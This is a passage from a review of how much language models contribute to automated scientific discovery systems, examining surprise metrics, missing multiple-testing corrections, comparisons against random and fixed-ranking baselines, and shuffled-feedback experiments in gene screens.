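In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues revised much of the method. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (1), because previously a model that leaned only moderately towards a hypothesis could say "true" nearly every time. It can also decline to comment, and users can give the new evidence more or less weight than the old answers. The reward grows with the change in the mean, so the system no longer treats small and large shifts alike. A different selection rule replaced progressive widening, which had produced wide, shallow trees with rather simple hypotheses.

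Two later papers use an even simpler measure. They subtract the average score before the results from the average score afterwards, without carrying over the old answers. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) count a difference of at least 0.3 as a surprise. A shift from 0.10 to 0.45 now counts, although the model still rates the hypothesis as more likely false than true, while a shift from 0.45 to 0.60 does not. The test results from 2025 use the old definition and might not hold under the new one.

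The same paper examines a flaw that the revisions did not fix. The system asks for the model's initial belief without mentioning anything it has already found. If it finds that patients who live alone come back less often, it can count the same pattern among women as a new surprise, and then do the same for men.

To estimate how common this is, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues ran the system on five data sets with 200 hypotheses per run. They then measured the model's initial beliefs again after showing it the 25 most similar earlier findings. The average number of surprises per run fell 37 percent, from 85 to 53. Neuroscience experts who saw the five most similar findings judged that earlier results had largely implied 30 percent of the surprises in their field. For social science experts, the figure was 25 percent.

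When the search was rewarded only for surprises that survived this check, it found about as many of them as before. Choosing more carefully among the hypotheses the model had proposed worked better. The improved system drops duplicates, skips hypotheses whose answer earlier findings already suggest, and prefers those least like anything tested so far. With 500 hypotheses per run, it found 31 percent more surviving surprises, and removing duplicates alone accounted for about half of that gain. However, the filter may discard a hypothesis that deserves a second look with stronger evidence.

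### A surprise that was already in the literature

Ai2 released the code in July 2025 under the name AutoDS. Since February 2026, researchers have been able to run AutoDiscovery on Ai2's website, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per run. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that researchers had generated over 46,000 hypotheses there by 29 May, in fields from oncology to music cognition. That number measures how much the system was used and doesn't show how many of the hypotheses were true or new.

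The announcement's main example comes from breast cancer data. AutoDiscovery found that tumours with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in another gene, TP53, less often than chance would predict. The model's mean belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Ai2 suggests that the two mutations may help the tumour in the same way, or that cells with both may be unable to survive. It reports that the oncologists working with the system found the signal "striking".

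The pattern had been reported before. The review *Breast Cancer* (2020) describes an earlier analysis that found partial exclusivity between the two mutations in breast cancer, using The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. The oncologists' project with AutoDiscovery also used TCGA data, according to their own account, *Revealing What Was Missed* by Paulson, Stanton and Reitz. *A Comprehensive Survey of Genomic Mutations in Breast Cancer Reveals Recurrent Neoantigens* (2022) reports the pattern too. It lists PIK3CA and TP53 as the two most frequently mutated genes in its patients, so anyone checking pairs of genes by hand would probably have started with them.

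*Clinical next generation sequencing to identify actionable aberrations* (2015) found the same exclusivity across several cancers and noted that each mutation might simply dominate a different type of tumour, which is a less dramatic explanation than the ones Ai2 offers. In breast cancer, PIK3CA mutations are typical of luminal tumours and TP53 mutations of basal ones. According to the 2020 review, 17 percent of tumours of the most common luminal type have a TP53 mutation, compared with 88 percent of basal-like tumours.

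Cells with both mutations can survive. *S100a4 upregulation in Pik3caH1047R;Trp53R270H;MMTV-Cre-driven mammary tumors promotes metastasis* reports 678 tumours with both among 4,485 primary breast cancers. The combination is therefore not rare, though the frequencies in that data set would predict about 856 such tumours if the mutations were independent.

Paulson and colleagues were reassured that AutoDiscovery rated several well-established findings as unsurprising. The PIK3CA–TP53 pattern is a counterexample, since the model's initial belief in it was 0.50 even though the result had been published years earlier. Either the model had not learned the result in training or the question did not elicit it. A literature search before the run would catch such cases with little effort.

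The published change in the mean, from 0.50 to 0.82, also doesn't fit the formula from 2025. With 30 questions, a mean of 0.50 corresponds to 15 "true" answers. Even if all 30 later answers were "true", the new mean would be (1 + 15 + 30)/62 = 0.74, and asking more questions could never bring it above 0.75. The February revisions probably explain the 0.82. Counting the new evidence double would allow a mean of up to 0.83, and the mean could move further if the model had mostly declined to comment at first. If Ai2 used the simpler measure, 0.82 is the average of the later answers.

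### No correction for the number of tests

Neither Agarwal and colleagues (2025) nor *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues, 2026) describes any correction for the number of hypotheses in a run. Individual programs may correct for the tests inside one experiment, as a sample output from the Alzheimer's data appears to do, but this does not account for the hundreds of other experiments in the run. By contrast, *The somatic mutation profiles of 2,433 breast cancers* (2016) tested pairs of mutations with a false discovery rate of 10 percent, so about a tenth of the reported pairs should be false on average.

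Majumder and colleagues say that AutoDiscovery favours results that are reproducible across analyses. But their methods rank hypotheses by how much the model's belief shifts, and the ranking does not measure reproducibility. They acknowledge that some of the surprising hypotheses may be wrong, and they checked one finding in a second group of patients and in tissue samples.

They also report a run in which the system received only a basic description of the breast cancer data. It tested 100 hypotheses at about 19 cents and four minutes each. Of these, 89 were distinct and 27 gained support, but the researchers judged none clinically useful. The system did better after an oncologist commented on the results.

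At that price, a full run of 500 hypotheses costs about $95. If none of the relationships are real, testing each hypothesis once at the 5 percent threshold should produce about 25 false positives. Ranking by surprise makes this worse, because a false positive for a hypothesis the model rated unlikely shifts its probability estimate more than a real effect it had already rated likely.

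## How much does the model add to what is found?

Counting the discoveries that began as a language model's proposals usually overstates the model's value, because each proposal takes up a test that the rest of the system could have used for something else. Comparing the system with and without the model at the same budget would account for this, but nobody has done so for some systems, such as AutoDiscovery.

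Suppose the hospital can afford 100 tests of patient groups. A strategist picks 60 of the groups and a random draw picks the other 40. The run turns up eight real patterns, six among the strategist's groups and two among the random ones. If a random draw had picked all 100 groups, it would have found five. The strategist therefore raised the total from five to eight, and its net contribution is three:

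net contribution = true discoveries with the strategist − true discoveries without it, at the same budget

The other three of its six discoveries only replaced ones that the random draw missed because it had fewer tests. A model's net contribution can also be negative. In the architecture search described earlier, random swaps led to a better design than the model's choices did.

The answer depends on what replaces the model in the comparison. Random selection shows whether the model does better than chance. A fixed ranking, such as a list of known risk factors for hospital readmission, shows whether the model adds anything to what an analyst could look up in an afternoon. Where a standard statistical optimiser exists, it is the fairest replacement, because a competent team would otherwise use it. A model can do far better than random selection and still add nothing over a fixed ranking or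 an optimiser.

### A gene screen with the model removed

*CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful measurement of net contribution. It simulated a gene screen, an experiment in which biologists switch off genes to find which ones a line of cancer cells needs. The registered family, the list of candidates fixed in advance, contained 18,159 genes. Of these, 1,822 (10 percent) are real dependencies according to published measurements from DepMap, a public collection of such screens. The strategist never saw these labels. Each simulated reading was the gene's published effect plus random noise, and about one reading in ten also had a large false boost added.

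A run had 12 rounds of 40 readings. The first round tested 40 new genes. In each later round, 20 readings went to new genes and 20 to genes already tested, chosen by an ordinary rule that favoured those with high earlier readings. A run therefore covered 260 genes with 480 readings. The language model named the new genes, and a random draw filled any places it left empty. At the end, a statistical procedure certified the genes with strong enough evidence, aiming for a false discovery rate of at most 10 percent.

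The loop without the model chose all 260 genes at random. Chen and colleagues ran both versions 20 times in matched pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average numbers of discoveries per run were as follows.

| | New genes chosen | Discoveries certified |
|---|---|---|
| With the model: chosen by Qwen | 58 | 2.15 |
| With the model: chosen at random | 202 | 0.80 |
| With the model: total | 260 | 2.95 |
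| Without the model: chosen at random | 260 | 2.60 |

By a simple count, Qwen made 2.15 of the 2.95 discoveries, or 73 percent. But the random draw found 2.60 alone and only 0.80 alongside Qwen, so Qwen's picks displaced 1.80 discoveries. Qwen's net contribution was therefore 2.15 − 1.80 = +0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends well to either side of zero, from −1.05 to 1.75.

The displacement is surprisingly large. The random draw kept 202 of its 260 places, so at a constant rate it should have made about 2.0 discoveries. Timing probably explains the gap. The certification formula limits how much any one reading can count, and with so few discoveries a gene needs roughly nine to eleven high readings to pass. Since a gene gets at most one reading per round, only genes that enter in the first few of the 12 rounds can pass. In a later check, every model filled all 40 places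 in the first round. If Qwen did so here, it took the random draw's most valuable places. The need for early entry also means that the experiment mostly measures the quality of a strategist's early picks and is a poor test of the picks it makes after seeing many results.

### Listing the genes already tested

Qwen left most places empty because it kept naming genes it had already tested. The prompt showed it which genes had given high or low readings, but didn't ask it to avoid those genes. Chen and colleagues then listed the tested genes in the prompt and asked for new ones. They also tried two other small open models and one ranking made without a language model.

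| Source of the new genes | Discoveries certified | Net contribution | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.60 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.95 | +0.35 | −1.05 to 1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with list | 5.50 | +2.90 | 1.26 to 4.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.95 | +0.35 | −1.53 to 2.23 |
| Mistral-Nemo with list | 3.90 | +1.30 | −0.62 to 3.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.40 | +2.80 | 0.50 to 5.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with list | 5.65 | +3.05 | 1.12 to 4.98 |
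| Fixed ranking from other cell lines | 12.65 | +10.05 | 8.69 to 11.41 |

With the list, Qwen filled 176 places instead of 58. The share of its picks that were real dependencies barely changed, from about 22 percent to 23 percent, and both rates were roughly twice that of a random draw. Most of the gain seems to have come from Qwen following the instruction to name new genes.

The list's benefit to Qwen shrank from +2.55 discoveries in the first 20 pairs (the difference between +2.90 and +0.35) to +1.10 in 50 new runs, with an interval from −0.10 to 2.28. Some shrinkage was likely, because Chen and colleagues had made Qwen their main case after seeing that the list had a clear effect only for that model, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large. They had also changed how they simulated the noise, and repeating the original 20 runs with the new noise gave +2.00.

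The value of the list did not hold up, but the models still beat chance. In a separate comparison on the same 50 seeds, Chen and colleagues asked every strategist for five new genes in each round after the first. With the list, Qwen certified 4.32 discoveries, compared with 1.74 for a random draw, a lead of 2.58. Mistral-Nemo led by 1.84 and Llama by 2.70. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, but the model led in all three.

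A much simpler method, a fixed ranking of genes by their average effect in five other cancer cell lines, did far better. It works because many genes are essential to almost any cell. In the 50 new runs, the ranking averaged 16.12 certified discoveries, while the best language model averaged 5.08. About 94 percent of the genes it picked were real dependencies. The ranking is a demanding baseline because it uses the same kind of measurements that the search is meant to predict. A team working on a new kind of screen would not have such data, but a biologist who does should start with them.

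Increasing the number of readings would also have helped more than any of the three models. The loop without the model certified 11.30 discoveries when Chen and colleagues doubled the number of readings, and 20.20 when they quadrupled it.

These results come from small models, far from the frontier in 2026, and a simulation based on one cell line. Even the best model certified fewer than six of the 1,822 dependencies. The researchers didn't test whether the models had seen the DepMap results in training. If they had, their picks would look better than they would be in a new screen. A stronger model could plausibly name the commonly essential genes from memory and come much closer to the fixed ranking.

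### A test that passes with no model

Researchers often corrupt a language model's feedback to check whether the model is contributing to the search. They hide the earlier results or shuffle them among the candidates, and if the system then finds less, they conclude that the model had been using those results.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the loop without the model. The loop passed easily, certifying 2.60 discoveries with correct feedback and none with hidden or shuffled feedback. It passed because of the ordinary rule that chooses genes for repeat readings. When the results are correct, the rule returns to the genes that read high until a few of them have enough evidence, but shuffled results lead it to repeat the wrong genes. The three systems with language models also passed, but the test can't distinguish them from a system without a model. To test the model's use of feedback,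 researchers have to corrupt only the feedback the model receives and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

### How many runs a comparison needs

An interval from −1.05 to 1.75 is compatible with a model that does slight harm and with one that raises the number of discoveries by two-thirds. The interval's width also shows how many runs would have been needed to distinguish the two.

The first step is to recover the paired standard deviation, which measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from one pair to the next. The interval extends 1.40 on either side of its centre. For 20 pairs, it extends 2.093 standard errors, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by √20. So:

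standard deviation = 1.40 × √20 / 2.093 ≈ 3.0

The usual formula for the number of pairs is:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of one discovery per run, this comes to 7.84 × 9 ≈ 70 pairs. With only 20 pairs, the chance of detecting such a gain is about 30 percent. Detecting a true gain of 0.35 would take more than 550 pairs.

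The number of runs needed depends heavily on the comparison. In the 50 new runs, the interval for the effect of the list implies a standard deviation of about 4.3, so detecting an effect of one discovery would take more than 140 runs of each version. A team therefore needs a small pilot before it can plan the main experiment.

Running seventy pairs is feasible in a simulation. In a laboratory, it would require 140 separate screens and, at 480 readings each, more than 67,000 readings. For expensive experiments, the realistic option is to replay the choice of candidates on existing results.

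### Where random choice did much worse

In several other systems, performance fell considerably when researchers replaced the model's choices with random ones. *EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for chatbots that stores facts from long conversations and retrieves them to answer questions. GPT-5.1 reads a log of the questions the system answered wrongly and proposes new retrieval settings, such as how many stored facts to fetch. The system tries the new settings and goes back to the best earlier ones if the score drops noticeably.

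After seven rounds, the full system scored 54.3 percent on LoCoMo, a test that measures how closely the wording of its answers matches the correct ones. When random changes to the same settings replaced GPT-5.1's proposals, the score fell by 9.63 points to 44.67 percent. That drop probably overstates the model's contribution, because a version with self-adjustment removed entirely lost only 2.03 points in the same set of experiments. That version's settings must already have been good, since the minimal settings from which the search started scored 30.5 percent.

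The system scored almost ten points higher with GPT-5.1 directing the search than with random search, and two points higher than with a good fixed configuration. Liu and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs, so even the two-point gain is uncertain. GPT-5.1 also saw the correct answers to the questions used for the final score, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions.

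*Phase-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search with LLM-Guided Proposal* (2026) describes a system that tunes the settings of chip-design software, where improving one property of a chip can worsen another. Its error measures how far the trade-offs it found fall short of a reference set, so lower is better. At the same budget, replacing the language model's proposals with random ones from the same ranges raised the error substantially, from 0.061 to 0.141 on one chip design and from 0.069 to 0.221 on another. On the first design, however, the best competing method had an error of 0.124, so random proposals were a weaker baseline than the tools an engineer could already use. This comparison covered only two of the paper's six designs.

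Replacing the model with random choices can also remove information that the model used. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a language model improves the configuration of personal AI software that runs on a user's own devices. It chooses from a fixed catalogue of edits, such as switching to a different model or changing how text is generated. At the same budget, the language model beat random edits from the same catalogue by an average of 14.0 points on four benchmarks. But the random version received no information about which tasks had failed. An evolutionary search that did have this information trailed the language model by 10.0 points. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from using information about failures, which a simpler program could also do.

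The agent in *AblateCell* (2026) had a similar advantage over chance. It had to find which components matter most in three programs that predict how cells respond to changes such as the loss of a gene. Random selection found 13.3 percent of the critical components, a rule of thumb found 40.0 percent, and the agent found 93.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rule of thumb alone closed a third of the gap between chance and the agent. These percentages would fit 2, 6 and 14 out of 15, so the sample may be very small. The agent also used a separate algorithm to decide which components to try next, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the language model itself contributed.

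A search directed by a language model can do better or worse than no search, depending on the model. *LLMZero* (2026) used a tree search to choose training settings for another language model, and varied only the model that made the proposals and decided when to stop a run early. The default settings, with no search, gave a test accuracy of 44.0 percent. The search reached 39.5 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5, 55.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. The study did not run the same search with random proposals, so it is unknown how much of the 17.5-point gain with Opus a random search would have achieved. But the differences between models are a good reason not to extend the results for Qwen2.5-7B to frontier models.

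### Against a good default or a standard optimiser

Frontier models look less impressive when compared with a competent replacement. The tuning study *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* found a second form of misplaced credit. The advisory system started by scoring a fixed default configuration, before it consulted any language model. This default reached 88.7 percent accuracy in cross-validation, a check that repeatedly holds back part of the training data. Random search averaged 83.7 percent on its first trial, so the system appeared to lead by five points.

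The language model, Claude Haiku, improved on the default by 0.40 points over the full budget of 12 evaluations, but showed no gain on a separate test set. When random search also started from the default, the language model led by 0.20 points after two evaluations. Random search had caught up by the fifth and was 0.37 points ahead by the twelfth.

Repeating the experiment with seven models changed the findings on only one of the eight data sets. On that data set, random search reached 82 percent on the test set, while Claude Haiku stayed near the default's 73.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max matched random search at 82 percent but did not beat it, and GPT-5 reached 75 percent.

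*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for laboratory experiments. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven sets of published results to search. The tasks included finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction and the best variant of a protein. In each of ten rounds, each model chose 3 to 10 experiments and received the recorded outcomes. The scores were scaled so that random choice got 0 and the best statistical optimiser for each data set got 1.

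No model's average score reached 1, though the models beat the best optimiser on two data sets, one on materials for solar cells and one on short protein fragments that clump together. On others they fell short, sometimes scoring below random choice. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ingredient that worked best, which random choice would have tried occasionally.

Akke and colleagues also estimated how much the models' chemical knowledge helped. They disguised each task by replacing the chemicals' names with unrelated words, such as kinds of car and tree, so that the models had to rely on the results alone. Knowing the real chemicals saved about one round of experiments on average, with an interval from −0.21 to 2.58 rounds. Saving one round in ten would be useful in a laboratory, but the estimate is too uncertain to count on in any particular project.

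If the model's knowledge is worth roughly one early round, a sensible design would use it only at the start. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes such a system for gene screens. A language model guides the first picks, when there are few results to learn from, and then a selection program trained on past screens takes over.

### Features and causal graphs

In feature construction, researchers have mostly compared complete tools. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) tested several methods that use GPT-4o to write new columns for 13 data sets. These methods generally led to better predictions than OpenFE and AutoGluon, two automatic tools that work without a language model. This is encouraging because people use both tools in practice. But the tools differ from the GPT-4o methods in more than the source of their proposed columns, so the result doesn't show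 how much of the advantage comes from GPT-4o.

Deleting the model's output without replacing it is even less informative. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025) describes a system that predicts which start-up companies will succeed, partly from features that a language model derives from information about the founders. With these features, the companies it selected succeeded at 10.4 times the base rate, compared with 4.6 times when it used only the remaining 38 ordinary features. Because nothing replaced the missing features, the comparison shows that the information about founders is valuable, but not that a language model was needed to extract it.

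Causal discovery tries to work out which variables influence which others. A language model can help by stating in advance which influences are plausible. The engine in *PRCD-MAP* (2026) combines such a statement with the data. It can also run on the data alone, so the comparison removes the model and changes nothing else. With the model's statements, the engine was more likely to rank a real influence above a false one. The probability rose by 0.067 on air-quality data and by 0.089 on medical data. The researchers tried five versions of the statement on each data set, and the engine did better with each of the ten than it did alone.

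These gains are modest but consistent. They may partly reflect memorisation, because many causal-discovery benchmarks are old and public, and gains from memorisation would not carry over to new data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) gave models the name of a well-known data set and part of its causal graph, and asked for the rest. The models did well enough to suggest that they had memorised the graphs.

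### Planted patterns in large tables

For data mining, the closest 2026 comparison with a recent model is *Searching for What Matters* (2026). It introduces a benchmark of 15 artificial tables with 1 to 10 million rows each. The column names and value ranges come from real data sets, and the researchers planted 351 patterns in the tables. One table, based on American hospital records, has readmission within 30 days as its target. A typical pattern is a threshold beyond which the outcome becomes more likely, or an effect that holds for only some of the people.

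Each method received a table and a target but no question. Each claim it made had to state the variables, the direction and size of the effect, and any conditions. The researchers checked each claim by changing the variables in the simulator that had generated the data. Precision is the share of claims that were correct, and recall is the share of planted patterns that the method found. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

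| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ranking, no language model | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Subgroup search, no language model | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model with 1,000 sample rows, no computation | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The last four methods all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and HypAgent is the system the paper proposes. If the results are taken at face value, the model accounts for nearly all of the performance, because F1 is 0.05 for the subgroup search and up to 0.49 with the model.

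However, the subgroup search was a weak baseline. It examined only one attribute at a time, while many of the planted patterns involve two or more. An engine that tested combinations of three conditions, as in the hospital example, might have done much better. The scoring rules also required the size of each effect to within 10 percent, which conventional engines do not normally estimate in the form the benchmark uses.

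The benchmark also favoured the language model. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, generated the planted patterns from the column names and the target. Sonnet 4.6 was given the same names, and the two models may well generate similar guesses. The version of Sonnet that could not run computations still recovered a third of the patterns. A language model may be much worse at guessing the patterns in real data, which no model invented.

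The evaluation does not test HypAgent without its strategist, but part of that comparison would be easy to build. In each round, the model names six directions, and a program measures how much of the unexplained variation in the outcome each one accounts for in a sample of 1,000 rows. Since no table has more than 65 columns, the program could measure every column and pick the best without the model's suggestions. The model's net contribution to this step could therefore be close to zero.

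The model probably contributes more in the next step, when it writes analyses to work out what form an effect takes and for whom it holds. Removing that step lowered F1 by 0.34, far more than any other change. HypAgent also failed most often at this step. It missed 172 planted patterns, and in 119 of those cases it had identified a relevant variable but described the effect wrongly.

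## Does the model learn from the engine's results?

A model can make a positive net contribution without learning anything during the search, because all its good proposals may come from its training. In the hospital example, before the engine has tested anything, a strategist could suggest patients who take many medicines, because medical papers link long lists of medicines to readmission. A later suggestion would depend on feedback if the engine reported that patients with kidney disease often come back and the strategist responded by suggesting patients with heart failure, which often accompanies kidney disease.

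If the model's proposals come from prior knowledge alone, a team could ask for one long list at the start and not consult the model again. In that case, the team should also expect the model to repeat its mistakes where the literature is wrong, since contrary results would not change its proposals.

### Separating knowledge from feedback

Researchers can tell the model which candidates the engine has tested but withhold the results. They can also shuffle the results, so that each tested candidate is shown with another's outcome. Shuffling keeps the prompt's length and number of successes the same and removes only the link between candidates and outcomes. If the model does as well with shuffled results as with the real ones, it was not using that link.

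However, shuffling can exaggerate the value of feedback, because a model that relies on false results will choose poor candidates and may do worse than with no results at all. The shuffled results must also go only to the model. Chen and colleagues found that a loop without the model passes the test if shuffling disrupts the loop's own selection rule.

A third test disguises the names of the genes or variables, for instance by writing "column 7" instead of "kidney disease", so that the model can't use what it knows about them. Combining this with withheld results gives four versions of a search. Suppose the hospital runs each version many times with 100 tests, and finds these average numbers of real patterns:

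| | Results withheld | Results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 9 | 12 |
| Disguised names | 4 | 5 |

Seeing the engine's results helps the model find three more patterns when it knows the names, but only one more when it doesn't. The other two require both knowledge and feedback. For example, a result about kidney disease can lead the model to heart failure only if it knows that the two are linked. So no single test can neatly separate how much of a model's success comes from knowledge and how much from learning.

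Akke and colleagues used disguised names to estimate the value of chemical knowledge. The main dispute about feedback, however, concerns gene screens, where researchers have mostly withheld or shuffled the results.

### BioDiscoveryAgent and the shuffled results

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model chooses genes for a screen. In each round, the model receives a description of the experiment and the results so far, writes a short reflection and a plan, and names 128 genes to test next. The researchers used completed screens and looked up the recorded effect of each gene the model chose. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system found an average of 21 percent more hits (genes with a strong enough effect) in five rounds than the best competing method on each data set.

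Roohani and colleagues ran three versions of the model on a screen for genes that affect interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein, to see where the hits came from. Each run had 30 rounds of 32 genes. One version was given the goal of the screen and the results, another only the goal, and the third only the results. The version with both did best. The version with only the results started badly but eventually overtook the one with only the goal, so the model seemed to be learning from the results. But it was also given the real gene names, so it could still use prior knowledge about those genes.

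Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They gave BioDiscoveryAgent shuffled measurements and shuffled hit labels on five data sets, with five rounds of 128 genes and five runs each. The average numbers of hits across the data sets were as follows.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
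| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models found slightly more hits with false feedback than with true feedback. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models were choosing genes from prior knowledge and ignoring the results. The researchers also had trouble reproducing the original system's performance from its public code. On one data set they found about 32 hits, while Roohani and colleagues had reported about 61. They suspect that updates to Claude caused the difference.

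They then compared the two open models with standard statistical methods. To give these methods the same starting knowledge, they supplied the language model's embedding of each gene, a list of numbers that represents the gene inside the model. One method, linear UCB, fits a linear relationship between those numbers and the outcome, then picks genes with high or uncertain predictions. The other, a Gaussian process, assumes that genes with similar embeddings have similar effects.

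At least one of the two methods beat the language model in nine of ten comparisons. The Gaussian process scores are identical for Llama and Qwen, which is odd because the two models should produce different embeddings. But linear UCB alone beat the language model in eight of the ten. The open models' embeddings therefore held useful information that the models failed to use when they chose genes themselves.

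### A hybrid with nearest-neighbour search

Gupta and colleagues responded by giving the model a smaller job. In their hybrid, the model names five genes per round, and a program fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to those five. The program measures similarity using data on how genes behaved in earlier screens of cancer cells.

With Llama, the hybrid averaged 87 hits, compared with 45 for BioDiscoveryAgent using a search tool based on the same similarity data. Linear UCB, a purely statistical method, averaged 84, so the hybrid's advantage over it was small. The hybrid did better than linear UCB on three data sets and worse on two.

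The model's five choices did matter, because replacing Claude 4 Sonnet's choices with random genes lowered the average from 91 hits to 48. But Claude had seen the earlier results when it made those choices, so this comparison removes both its knowledge and its use of feedback. The gain could come entirely from knowledge, as the shuffled runs would suggest.

The hybrid did less well at finding molecules with a desired chemical property. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it beat linear UCB on only one of three data sets. Gupta and colleagues had expected language models to do worse on this task, because there are far more possible molecules than genes and there is little literature on most of them.

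### A newer model that did benefit

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and different data. The data were microscope images of cells in which biologists had switched off one of about 8,000 genes. The task was to find genes that change a particular feature of the image, such as the brightness of the nucleus under one stain. The study covered ten features, with ten runs per feature and ten rounds of 100 genes per run.

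| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 received | Average hits |
|---|---|
| No results | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results, more measurements and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits, and a Gaussian process found 19.5, although Wainrib and colleagues deliberately used a simple version. The model found 44 percent more hits in total with true results than with no results. On the three features with the fewest hits to find, it found 26 to 41 percent fewer hits with shuffled results than with none, so its choices clearly depended on the feedback.

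The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 20.1 hits to 21.8 with true results, which was not a statistically significant difference. This is probably partly because it often failed to act on its conclusions. With feedback, 45 percent of the genes it named were not on the list of genes in the screen, though they were real genes from sensible families, and random choices replaced them. For Sonnet 4.6, the share was 9 percent. The newer model may also know more biology or handle long prompts better, so following the list more closely may not explain all of its improvement.

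Sonnet 4.6 mostly learned by following up families of genes. When one member of a protein complex was a hit, it tested the other members. This depends heavily on prior knowledge, since the model has to know which genes belong to the complex. When it could not see the results, it went through the same broad categories in every round and did not return to the ones that had worked.

The prompt also made the task easier by listing the most common opening letters of the hit genes' names, as counted by a program. Related genes often share these letters, so a simple rule that tested genes with those letters might have found some of the extra hits. Wainrib and colleagues did not try such a rule, and their shuffled test can't show how much of the learning came from the program's counts.

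### Most of the score remains without results

*Biology-in-the-loop*, the September 2026 study of gene screens, tested more models on 20 screens. Each run again had ten rounds of 100 genes. The researchers withheld the hit labels but still listed the genes already tested. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice.

| Model | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
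| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

Every model did worse without the labels, which is good evidence that learning from feedback is not peculiar to Claude. But the loss was only about 0.3 each time, so the models kept roughly 90 percent of their scores. (Kimi and Claude often named fewer than 100 genes, which lowered their scores in both columns.)

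The researchers also trained a small network on 1,349 earlier screens. Part of its training rewarded it for finding hits that it would have missed without the results. In one test screen, the results from the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its next batch from 7 to 11. The network started more slowly than the language models but improved more as results came in. Its final score was 4.83, about the same as the 4.81 of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model in the study. A combination that used a language model for three rounds and the network for the other seven scored highest, at 5.67.

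That result supports Gupta and colleagues' idea of leaving adaptation to a statistical program, but not their hybrid, which scored only 2.39 on these screens. The version of Wainrib and colleagues' system that keeps a list of hypotheses scored 2.76. Both did worse than the stronger language models given a plain prompt, though such scores also depend on which model runs each system.

### Why the studies disagree

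| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues | *Biology-in-the-loop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Two small open models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Five models, mostly from 2026 |
| Control | Shuffled results | Withheld and shuffled results | Withheld results |
| Rounds | 5 of 128 genes | 10 of 100 genes | 10 of 100 genes |
| Share of genes tested | Under 4 percent | About 13 percent | About 5 percent |
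| Gain from true results | None detected | 44 percent with Sonnet 4.6 | 8 to 14 percent |

Newer models are the obvious explanation, and the difference between the two Sonnet versions supports it. The number of rounds probably matters too. In Roohani and colleagues' experiment on the interferon-gamma screen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited from the results over 30 rounds of 32 genes. On the same screen with five rounds of 128 genes, Gupta and colleagues counted 78.8 hits with true results and 79.4 with shuffled ones. With five rounds, a model has only four chances to use earlier results. In the imaging experiment, the advantage of feedback also grew over successive rounds.

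The gain also depends on the data set. In the imaging experiment, it ranged from 1.5 hits on one feature to 26.1 on another, and it was largest where the hits belonged to recognisable families. A model searching among unrelated genes would have less to learn from the results.

Both sides of the original dispute used completed screens, and *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) points out that neither let the model measure a gene again. A live screen would return some false hits, and the shuffled runs suggest that a model that trusts its feedback could waste part of the budget on them. Current models do learn from results, but most of the hits they find in these tests don't depend on that learning, and it may not hold up when measurements are noisy.

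### One recommendation or many

Feedback might be more useful when the model adjusts a whole program instead of naming candidates. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested this on 36 sets of protein measurements. Each set covers thousands of variants of one protein, and each variant has a single amino acid changed. A small prediction program learns from 96 measured variants, about one laboratory plate, then receives 96 more in each of six rounds.

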